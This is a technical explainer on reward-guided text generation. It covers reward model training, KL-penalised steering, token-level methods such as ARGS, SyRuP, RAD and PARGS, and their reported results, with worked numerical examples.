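# Reward models that steer text generation token by token, and the risks of optimising against them

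## How text is generated and what a reward model scores

Reward-guided decoding controls the text that a language model writes without changing the model. A second model, the reward model, scores possible continuations of the unfinished reply, and the decoding procedure makes high-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. Developers use this method to make replies more helpful, less toxic or more relevant to the question. The main risk is that the score only approximates what people want, so raising it past some point makes the text worse.

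### From probabilities to text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prefix, which is the prompt plus the reply so far, to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Because multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, practitioners usually add log-probabilities instead.

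Decoding turns these probabilities into text. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a vocabulary of three tokens with raw scores of 3, 2 and 0. If the prompt is "How was the soup?", the tokens might be "good", "cold" and "purple". Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The log-probabilities are −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35, so they differ by exactly as much as the raw scores.

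| Decoding rule | "good" | "cold" | "purple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Top-k with k = 2, temperature 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Beyond Tokens* that it can miss a very probable word that comes after a less probable one, and that it tends to produce repetitive text. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature divides every raw score before the softmax, so a value below 1 sharpens the distribution and a value above 1 flattens it. According to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), lower temperatures improve quality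 but reduce variety.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from those. It excludes the rest because even a small chance of drawing an implausible token at each step adds up over a long text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if such tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, the model is practically certain to draw at least one over 500 tokens. Everything after that token builds on the mistake. A fixed k excludes good tokens where many continuations are reasonable and lets in bad ones where only one or two are. In reward-guided decoding, k also limits how many candidates the reward model has to score.

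### How a reward model learns from pairs

A language model's probabilities reflect the text it learned from, which includes plenty that nobody would want in a reply. People find it hard to score a reply but fairly easy to say which of two is better, so developers collect comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A language model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers then copy the language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities, and train this modified copy on the comparisons. Another AI model can make the picks instead of a person.

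The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each reply has a reward r, and that the probability of one reply winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

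loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the reply that the person chose and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −1, σ(−1) would be 0.269, and the loss would be 1.313. Training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly leads to a larger correction. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still describes this loss as the default for training reward models on pairs.

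The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of replies to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change it. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and the training doesn't make the scores of replies to different prompts comparable.

### Why the score is only a proxy

The reward model outputs the proxy reward, the number that decoding optimises. The true reward is the quality that this number is supposed to measure. Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so experimenters usually have a stronger model judge the results instead.

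One source of the gap is noise in the comparisons. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects agreement rates from the main early studies. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, and annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in one study and 63% in another. The annotators were also a narrow group, mostly crowdworkers from the United States and Southeast Asia. A reward model inherits these problems and adds errors of its own. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model from PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. It ranked 80% of the training pairs as the annotators had, but only 71% of the test pairs. The 63% figure comes from the same Anthropic project, so much of the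 shortfall may be due to the labels, and a larger reward model would not necessarily remove it.

The assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model can also introduce errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in reward matters, and it makes no difference who the annotator is. The book adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarises a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues for preferences that depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who is asking. In that case, training on uniformly drawn pairs ranks replies by their average chance of winning and ignores how much each win or loss matters. Suppose 60 users in 100 slightly prefer reply A to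 reply B, a gain of 1 each, while A harms the other 40, a loss of 5 each. On average A is worse by 1.4, but it wins 60% of comparisons, so the trained reward model scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More data of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

### Reward minus a penalty for distance

Maximising the reward outright is a bad idea because the proxy has errors, and would be even if the reward model were perfect, as Korbak and colleagues show. The distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring reply, so the model loses its variety and its probabilities no longer reflect uncertainty. In practice, models trained this way produce less fluent, more repetitive text.

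The standard remedy penalises distance from the base model, the language model that writes the text before any steering. KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures that distance:

KL(steered ‖ base) = sum over all replies y of steered(y) × log(steered(y) / base(y))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the steered one puts its weight on replies that the base model would rarely write. The penalised objective is then

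expected reward − (1/w) × KL(steered ‖ base)

where w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the penalty is infinite and the base model stays as it was; a large w lets the reward dominate. Rafailov and colleagues write β for 1/w. They give a second reason for the penalty, which is that it holds the text close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

The best possible distribution under this objective has a simple form:

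steered(y) = base(y) × exp(w × r(y)) / Z, where Z = sum over all replies of base(y) × exp(w × r(y))

Multiplying the objective by w and substituting the formula above gives log Z − KL(p ‖ steered), where p is any distribution and "steered" is the one the formula defines. Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals the steered distribution. In logarithms, the formula adds w × r(y) to the base model's log-probability and subtracts the constant log Z.

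To apply the formula to the soup example, suppose each of the three tokens is a complete reply and a faulty reward model gives 0 to "good", 1 to "cold" and 2 to "purple". At w = 1 the probabilities become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, expected reward rises from 0.33 to 0.73, and the KL divergence is 0.22 nats. At w = 3 the probabilities become 0.035, 0.259 and 0.705, which are the starting probabilities in reverse order. Expected reward is now 1.67 and the KL divergence is 2.01 nats. This is over-optimisation, because the steering has raised expected reward by making "purple" the most likely answer to "How was the soup?"

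With three replies, Z is a sum of three terms, but a real model has far more possible replies. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) puts typical vocabularies at 20,000 tokens or more. With 20,000 tokens, there are about 10^430 possible replies of 100 tokens, and computing each term of the sum requires running both models. *C2-DPO* (2025) calls Z "generally intractable". Estimating it from a sample works poorly when w is large, because rare replies with high rewards then dominate the sum. In the example at w = 3, "purple" accounts for 70% of Z, though the base model writes it only 3.5% of the time. Writing token by token has the same difficulty, because choosing the next token exactly as the formula requires means summing over every way the reply could continue after each candidate. Practical steering methods estimate that sum instead, often with a prefix scorer, a model trained to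 score unfinished replies.

### Three places to use the score

Developers can apply the reward during training, after the model has written several replies, or while it is writing.

Training changes the language model's weights so that it writes high-scoring replies by itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights under a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues describe this procedure as complex and often unstable, since it involves several models and continual sampling of new text. Their alternative trains directly on the comparisons and avoids computing the normalising constant Z, which cancels when the reward of one reply is subtracted from that of another reply to the same prompt. Both methods do their extra computation during training, so writing a reply afterwards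 takes no more computation than before. But using a different reward, or a different balance between rewards, requires training the model again.

In best-of-n, the base model writes n whole replies, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The base model's weights don't change. Writing the replies takes n times as much computation, and the user sees nothing until all n are complete. *DIRECTOR* (2022) points out that choosing among replies helps only if one of them is good. If the base model writes an acceptable reply once in a hundred attempts, 16 attempts will include one only about 15% of the time.

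Steering intervenes before the reply is complete, so it can give more weight to a promising beginning that the base model would seldom have followed. However, the reward model has to run throughout generation. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, identifies querying it for each candidate token at every step as the main inefficiency. Steering also needs the base model's token scores at each step, and Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) note in *PREADD* that some commercial interfaces make these inconvenient to get.

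Despite those drawbacks, developers still have good reasons to keep the base model frozen. Some cannot retrain it because they lack the computing power or access to the weights. Others want to change the guidance strength from one request to the next, or to combine several rewards without fixing the proportions in advance. Developers can also swap in a different base model. Mudgal and colleagues trained a prefix scorer for one PaLM 2 model, attached it to two others without retraining, and found that it still worked about as well as best-of-n.

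### From attributes to preferences

Steering a frozen model is older than preference-trained reward models. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) guided a 345-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 towards a topic or a sentiment. A small classifier judged the text, and its gradients altered the language model's internal activations several times for every token. PPLM already needed a KL term, because without one the text soon degenerated into "fooling examples", which satisfied the classifier but read badly. Krause and colleagues scored the entire vocabulary at once, using a 345-million-parameter model to compare how likely each token was under a wanted and an unwanted label. Their method took 0.095 seconds per token to guide the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, compared with 3.116 for PPLM and 0.060 with no guidance. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein,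 2021) trained a predictor to judge from a prefix whether the finished text would have the desired attribute, and multiplied the probabilities of the 200 most likely tokens by its estimates. It completed 44% of 154 Shakespearean couplets in the correct metre and rhyme, while PPLM and the unguided GPT-2 Medium completed none correctly. These methods all steered towards an attribute that somebody had defined beforehand. From 2023, researchers began to use reward models for the same kind of steering. Wu's survey follows this work from Reward-Augmented Decoding (2023), which added a reward score to the token likelihoods to control toxicity and sentiment, to ARGS (2024), which did much the same with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Mudgal and colleagues, in work first released in 2023, connected this kind of steering to the penalised objective.

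## Scoring candidate tokens at each step

The simplest way to steer with a reward model is to score each likely next token before choosing one. *ARGS*, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), describes a plain version of this procedure.

### The procedure

To write one token, ARGS goes through five steps:

1. The base model computes a log-probability for every token that could follow the prefix, and the procedure keeps the k likeliest.
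2. The procedure appends each of these candidates to the prefix. This gives k unfinished replies that differ only in their last token.
3. The reward model scores each unfinished reply.
4. The procedure adds w times the reward to the candidate's log-probability.
5. The greedy version takes the candidate with the highest total. The sampled version divides the totals by a temperature, applies the softmax and draws one candidate at random.

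The text with its new token becomes the next prefix, and the steps repeat until the reply is long enough. In symbols, the score of a candidate token v is

score(v) = log base(v | prefix) + w × r(prefix + v)

The sampled version resembles the formula for the best steered distribution over whole replies. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write it, at temperature 1, as

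steered(v | prefix) = base(v | prefix) × exp(w × r(prefix + v)) / Z

Here Z is easy to compute, because it sums over the candidate tokens only. But the two formulas don't generally give the same text. The exact rule needs a sum over every possible continuation, whereas ARGS uses one score for the unfinished text. That score may be unreliable if the reward model was trained only on finished replies. ARGS also adds a reward at every token, so it uses 128 scores for a 128-token reply instead of the single score in the exact formula. Rashid and colleagues consider it unclear whether the ARGS rule even approximates the exact one.

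### A worked example

Suppose that k is 3 and the candidates are A, B and C, which together hold almost all of the base model's probability. The reward model ranks them in the opposite order from the base model.

| Token | Log-probability | Reward | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.1 | **−0.5** | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| B | −1.2 | 0.9 | −1.2 | **−0.3** | 0.6 |
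| C | −2.4 | 1.7 | −2.4 | −0.7 | **1.0** |

Greedy decoding selects A at w = 0, B at w = 1 and C at w = 2. The choice changes from A to B at w = 0.875 and from B to C at w = 1.5. At w = 1, B has the highest combined score, although A is more likely and C has a higher reward.

Sampling at temperature 1 shifts the probabilities gradually:

| w | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
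| 0 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0.73 |

Raising w from 0 to 1 increases expected reward by 0.34, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds another 0.37, but the second step adds three times as much KL divergence. Greedy selection puts all the probability on one token, C, which raises the divergence further, to 2.4 nats.

These figures are for a single token. The KL divergence of a whole reply is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so 128 steps like this one at w = 1 would add up to about 23 nats. The total for a real reply would usually be lower, because at many steps one token is so likely that the reward hardly changes the choice.

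### What each setting does

The guidance strength, w, sets how heavily reward counts relative to the base model's log-probability. At w = 2, a reward advantage of 0.8 outweighs a log-probability deficit of up to 1.6, so a token can outscore another that is almost five times more likely under the base model.

The effect of w depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward and halving w changes nothing, because the reward affects the choice of token only through w multiplied by the differences in reward between candidates. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) used nearly the same rule as sampled ARGS, with a reward model trained to give scores between 0 and 1 and weights from 10 to 500. At w = 100, a difference of 0.01 in that reward counts as much as one nat of log-probability.

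A setting that suits one pair of models can therefore fail on another. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) applied ARGS to the Tulu 2 models and found that w = 1.5, the value Khanov and colleagues had chosen for LLaMA-7B, produced gibberish. The largest value that avoided this was 0.4. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model misjudged unfinished text, especially in the longer replies they tested. They had also trained a new reward model, and a wider spread in its scores would have had the same effect as a larger w.

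The number of candidates, k, limits how unlikely a chosen token can be. Suppose the example had a fourth token, D, with a log-probability of −7 (about 1 chance in 1,100) and a mistaken reward of 5. At w = 2, D's score would be 3, higher than C's. With k = 3, the reward model never scores D. But a fixed k can still include a poor token, as in ordinary top-k sampling.

How much k matters depends on how the procedure picks from the candidates. Deng and Raffel sampled from GPT-2 Large, guided by a smaller GPT-2 trained to detect toxic comments. At w = 100, raising k from 20 to 50 barely changed the average toxicity score of the worst of 25 continuations, which went from 0.148 to 0.146. But perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 13.7 to 19.0. Khanov and colleagues saw only slight differences between k = 10 and k = 40 with greedy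 choice. This is probably because sampling sometimes draws an unlikely token whatever its reward, while greedy choice picks such a token only if it has a large reward advantage.

Temperature applies only to the sampled version. It divides the whole score, so lowering it amplifies the base model's and the reward model's contributions equally and leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. In the example at w = 1, halving the temperature raises B's probability from 0.39 to 0.44, whereas doubling w instead makes C the most likely token.

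### The ARGS experiments

Khanov and colleagues ran their main test on LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, known as HH-RLHF, which include 112,000 training examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies, then trained a reward model starting from the fine-tuned copy. The reward model ranked 74.58% of the validation pairs as the annotators had. They set w to 1.5 and k to 10, the values that gave the highest average reward on validation data, and limited replies to 128 tokens.

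The automatic evaluation measured average reward, diversity and coherence. Average reward is the mean score from the same reward model that steers the text. Diversity falls when a reply repeats sequences of two, three or four tokens. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the reply.

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
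| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.783 | 0.551 |
| ARGS, greedy | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |
| ARGS, sampled | 6.56 | 0.772 | 0.525 |

ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. This percentage has little meaning because only differences between rewards matter, and adding 10 to every score would shrink it to about 7%. Some increase was also expected, because ARGS selects tokens using the same score that the experiment reports. Of the two versions of ARGS, greedy selection gets more reward and sampling produces more varied text. Both produce slightly less coherent text than ordinary decoding.

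The comparison judged by OpenAI's GPT-4 is better evidence. Khanov and colleagues drew 300 test prompts and had GPT-4 rate pairs of replies, shown in random order, from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and relevance. Greedy ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time against greedy decoding, but only 54.33% against top-k sampling, which uses no reward model. It won or tied 55.33% of the time against nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens that together reach a chosen probability.

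These rates count ties in favour of ARGS. In similar tests by Xu and colleagues, 5% to 8% of comparisons were ties. At that rate, ARGS would have beaten top-k sampling in 46% to 49% of cases and lost in 46%, which is close to no difference. The baselines also seem to rank differently under the reward model and GPT-4. Top-k sampling has a lower reward score than greedy decoding, but did much better against ARGS in the GPT-4 comparisons. So part of ARGS's gain over greedy decoding may come from avoiding greedy decoding's weaknesses, which sampling does without a reward model.

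The published examples fit that reading. When a user asked for help with a Christmas light show, the greedy output repeatedly asked how many strings of lights to connect, while the ARGS output suggested lights, power strips, timers and a test run. When another user wanted a lightly insulated, weather-resistant winter glove, the greedy output showed no understanding of the question. The ARGS output recommended leather gloves, then kept listing their merits, including durability three times.

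Khanov and colleagues also compared ARGS with two methods that train the language model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains directly on comparisons. For this test, they used Meta's OPT-1.3b, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and a reward model with 350 million. The comparisons came from a different dataset, Stanford Human Preferences.

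| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, greedy (w = 2, k = 10) | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

In a separate GPT-4 comparison, ARGS won or tied 72.33% of the time against PPO. The reward comparison is less fair to DPO, which never trains against the reward model that supplies the scores. DPO's diversity of 0.096 indicates very repetitive text, so the DPO model tested may have been a weak example of the method.

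### Results on other models

ARGS's good result against DPO on OPT-1.3b didn't carry over to the larger LLaMA-7B. Xu and colleagues repeated the LLaMA-7B test with the fine-tuned model and reward model that Khanov and colleagues had released, and trained their own DPO version for comparison. GPT-4 preferred DPO in 70.67% of cases and ARGS in 24.44%. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival steering method, but they kept the original settings for ARGS, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the result.

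Rashid and colleagues, who also had a competing method, found that the benefit of ARGS varied with the task. They scored 100 outputs per method using a reward model for finished replies. For summaries of Reddit posts by GPT-2 Large, ARGS raised the average score from −0.11 with top-k sampling to 1.57, compared with 0.81 for DPO and 2.41 for PPO. For dialogue with Llama-2-7b, the average rose from −1.42 to −0.97. With Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, a broader set of prompts, it rose from −0.18 to 0.01, which is within the margin of error. In English-to-German translation with Gemma-2b, ARGS scored 29.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, compared with 31.7 for greedy decoding. That drop is also within the margin of error.

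### How researchers use the rule now

Researchers have kept the basic rule and changed where the reward comes from. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this kind of steering as a decoding-time counterpart to reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies it to recommender systems that write an item's identifier as a sequence of codes. A small scorer attached to the frozen recommender rates each candidate code given the codes already chosen. Its reward estimates how much better a code fits positive than negative user feedback, so adding it to the log-probability works like updating a prior on new evidence.

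Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, use the rule to make models follow system prompts more closely. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message to set a role, a style, a format or safety rules. Their method adds two terms to the base model's log-probability:

score(v) = log base(v | prefix) + w × r(v) + c × Δ(v)

The first addition, r(v), is a learned reward for following the system prompt. Kim and colleagues train a small scoring component on top of the frozen base model, rather than training a separate reward model. At each step, the component compares the text so far with the base model's internal representation of the system prompt, picks out the relevant parts of that representation, and combines them with the current state of the reply into a list of numbers. The reward for a token is the product of this list and the base model's existing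 list of numbers for that token. A single calculation therefore scores all the candidates, whereas ARGS has to run its reward model on each one.

The training data are about 65,000 pairs of replies to the same request. The rejected reply in each pair follows a different system prompt, so it is usually sensible but ignores this developer's instructions. A reply's reward is the average of its token rewards, and training uses the Bradley-Terry loss.

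The second addition, the contrastive term Δ(v), amplifies the effect that the system prompt already has, and it needs no training. The base model runs again with a neutral system prompt, and Δ(v) is the token's log-probability under the real prompt minus its log-probability under the neutral one. Suppose the real prompt asks for formal language. "Sure" has a log-probability of −1 under that prompt and −0.5 under the neutral one, while "Certainly" has −2 and −3. The differences are −0.5 and +1, so with c = 2 and the learned reward left out, "Sure" scores −2 and "Certainly" scores 0.

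Kim and colleagues set w = 0.05, c = 2 and k = 10, and chose tokens greedily. They tested the method on Multifaceted-Bench, a set of 921 requests with detailed system prompts, and had GPT-4o mini grade the replies from 1 to 5. GenARM in the table is Xu and colleagues' method, which uses a reward model trained to score individual tokens.

| Base model | Unguided | ARGS | Best-of-n (n = 4) | GenARM | SyRuP |
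|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.60 | 3.74 | 3.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.81 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 4.08 | 4.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.91 | 4.00 | 4.04 | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.36 | not reported | not reported | 4.46 | 4.52 |

SyRuP scores highest throughout, and on the three smaller models its lead over GenARM is larger than chance variation between prompts would explain. ARGS makes almost no difference, though Kim and colleagues ran it only at w = 1, whereas they chose SyRuP's weights using a fifth of the same benchmark. SyRuP's gain over the unguided model shrinks from 0.70 points on the smallest model to 0.16 on the largest, which already follows the prompts well without guidance.

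Much of SyRuP's gain may not be specific to the system prompt. Kim and colleagues regraded the Qwen2.5-1.5B replies against criteria written for the same request but different system prompts. SyRuP's score fell to 3.58 and the unguided model's to 3.12. The remaining lead of 0.46 is about two thirds of the original, which suggests that SyRuP also improves replies in ways that raise scores under most of the criteria.

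SyRuP's results on other tests were mixed. On IFEval, which uses a program to check instructions such as avoiding commas, SyRuP raised the share of prompts for which Qwen2.5-1.5B met every instruction from 31.5% to 41.2%. However, GenARM reached 41.0%, and SyRuP had no clear advantage over the strongest rivals on any of the three smaller models. When the user's instructions contradicted the system prompt over several turns, Qwen2.5-1.5B obeyed the system prompt 25.0% of the time with SyRuP, 9.6% with GenARM and 6.5% unguided. On a Chinese benchmark, SyRuP satisfied more individual constraints than the unguided model but had fewer unbroken runs of successful turns.

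When each addition is tested alone on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the learned reward raises the Multifaceted-Bench score from 3.25 to 3.43, while the contrastive term raises it to 3.68. The two rank candidates almost independently, which helps explain why they work better together. About 10% of the tokens that SyRuP selects are compromises, like B in the worked example, that neither the base model, the learned reward nor the contrastive term ranks highest.

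The learned reward also needs a small weight, w. With c fixed at 2, the score on the held-out four fifths of the benchmark was 3.96 at w = 0.05, 3.60 at 0.2, 2.15 at 0.5 and 1.42 at 1. Limiting the choice to ten likely tokens did not prevent this drop. Varying k from 3 to 100 at the chosen weights changed the score by less than 0.07.

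## Training a scorer that can judge unfinished text

ARGS scores unfinished replies with a reward model trained only on finished ones. Rashid and colleagues proved that this training does not constrain the scores of prefixes. The remedy is to train a prefix scorer, and researchers have found several ways to do that. They differ in the data they need and in what a prefix's score represents.

### Why full-reply training leaves prefix scores open

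The Bradley-Terry loss compares the rewards of two finished replies. The proof treats a reply's reward as the sum of its tokens' rewards, and a prefix's score as the sum up to that point. Training determines the total but not how it is divided among the tokens.

A three-token reply with a total reward of 6 could have token rewards of 2, 2 and 2, which give its first two prefixes scores of 2 and 4. It could also have token rewards of 50, −70 and 26, which give those prefixes scores of 50 and −20. Both sets of rewards fit the training data equally well, so a reward model that ranks every pair of finished replies correctly may still give a prefix any score.

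In one extreme case, every prefix scores zero and the whole reward comes at the last token. ARGS then adds zero to every candidate's log-probability until the last token, so it steers only that token. Raising w doesn't change the earlier tokens, because w multiplies zero.

The theorem describes what the loss allows, but a real network usually generalises somehow from finished text to unfinished text. ARGS improved Reddit summaries, which would be hard to explain if prefix scores carried no information. Still, prefix scores may carry much less information than full-reply scores. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries and cut three quarters of the pairs to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's choice matched theirs for 80% of the complete pairs but only 43% to 50% of the shortened ones, which is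 no better than chance. These figures are rough, because there were only about ten pairs at each length and people also find partial summaries hard to judge. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026) restates the theorem unchanged.

### Giving each prefix the label of the whole text

One remedy is to train on prefixes and give each the label of the text it came from. Deng and Raffel did this in Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), using texts with a label between 0 and 1, such as how toxic annotators found a comment. For a text of l tokens with label y, the loss is

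loss = sum over t of t × (score of the first t tokens − y)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

The factor t makes errors on longer prefixes count more. In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the label is 1 and the four scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.073.

Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average of the targets. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) points out that RAD's score for a prefix therefore estimates a weighted average of the labels of the training texts that begin with it. If "This film" opens 600 favourable reviews and 400 hostile ones of similar length, its score should be about 0.6. Most long prefixes occur only once in the data, so the scorer has to generalise from similar texts to score them.

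RAD's scorer reads from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change what it has computed for the earlier ones. The program caches those results and processes only the new token for each candidate. For m steps with k candidates each, this reduces the number of tokens processed from the order of km² to km. Scoring a 20-token continuation with k = 20 requires processing 400 tokens instead of 4,200, not counting the prompt.

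In the 2023 experiments, a GPT-2 Small scorer guided GPT-2 Large. RAD reached the lowest toxicity of any method in the comparison, including methods that retrain the language model. It also produced positive continuations of negative prompts more often than any other method, even though two of the others had trained against the classifier that judged the results. The same small scorer reduced toxicity in LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters. A prefix scorer can judge toxicity and sentiment fairly easily because a single word can reveal them, but whether a reply is helpful often depends on how it ends.

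PARGS, short for Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling, extends the idea to preference pairs. Rashid and colleagues cut both replies after the same number of tokens, i, and assume that the preferred reply also has the better beginning:

loss for length i = −log σ(r(first i tokens of preferred) − r(first i tokens of rejected))

That assumption fails for many individual pairs, since a good reply can begin badly. If both replies begin with the same i tokens, their scores at that length are always equal, so the scorer learns nothing from comparing them there. But with enough data and a flexible enough scorer, σ of the difference between two prefix scores equals the probability that a reply with one beginning beats a reply with the other. A prefix's PARGS score thus reflects how often replies that begin with it win.

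Training on every prefix would be slow, so Rashid and colleagues trained on a random sample. The average reward on the summary task was 1.64 when the sample had as many pairs as the original dataset, and 2.32 when it had 1.5 times as many. The reward then levelled off, at 2.36 with twice as many pairs and 2.23 with three times as many.

The main results and the ARGS scores come from the same tests, on Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset) and dialogue (HH-RLHF). The average rewards have standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3. CD-FUDGE, a method from Mudgal and colleagues, predicts the final reward.

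| Method | TL;DR, GPT-2 Large | HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| CD-FUDGE | 0.32 | −1.08 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 |
| PARGS, sampled | 2.36 | −0.88 |
| Best-of-n (n = 10) | 2.2 | 0.17 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not reported |

On TL;DR, PARGS clearly beats ARGS and comes close to PPO without changing the base model. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of ARGS 73% of the time. PARGS also scores higher than best-of-10. The gap is less than one standard error, but it was significant in a paired test.

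The dialogue results are much weaker. PARGS's lead over ARGS is well within the error, and best-of-10 scores much higher than both. GPT-4 also preferred best-of-10 to PARGS, by 53% to 36%, and DPO to PARGS, by 59% to 27%. The scorer in this test was about 20 times smaller than Llama-2-7b, which may have limited PARGS's performance. On UltraFeedback, with a larger scorer, PARGS scored 0.21, better than ARGS but far below the 1.15 of best-of-10.

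In English-to-German translation, greedy PARGS scored 1.5 BLEU points higher than ordinary greedy decoding. The stated errors are about 3.5 points, so the difference isn't evidence of an improvement.

PARGS's lead over ARGS on summaries also depends on the models. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with Llama-3.2-1B as both the base model and the starting point for the scorer. PARGS scored 1.56 and ARGS scored 1.46, with errors of nearly 0.2.

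### Predicting the average final reward

Mudgal and colleagues define the value of a prefix as the average reward of the finished replies that the base model would write from that point. Estimating this value requires the base model and a reward model that scores finished replies, but no labelled prefixes. Their method, controlled decoding (CD), has two versions.

CD-FUDGE adapts Yang and Klein's FUDGE. The base model writes replies, the reward model scores each finished one, and the prefix scorer learns to predict that score from every prefix:

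loss = ½ × sum over t of (V(first t tokens) − r(whole reply))²

Here V is the scorer's prediction. The loss resembles RAD's without the weights, but the base model writes the replies, so the average is over continuations that this model would write. Each target is noisy because it comes from a single reply.

CD-Q reduces that noise by using the scorer's own predictions one token ahead:

target for a prefix = sum over tokens v of base(v | prefix) × V(prefix + v)

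CD-Q trains the scorer to predict a target value for each prefix. When the reply is finished, the target is its reward. Otherwise, the target is the average of the scorer's predicted values for the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For example, if two possible next tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and predicted values 1 and −1, the target is 0.6. Over many updates, the final reward comes to influence predictions for earlier and earlier prefixes. CD-Q can learn from replies written by any model or person, but it needs the base model's probabilities during training. In an experiment that used reply length as the reward, its predictions were much less noisy than CD-FUDGE's.

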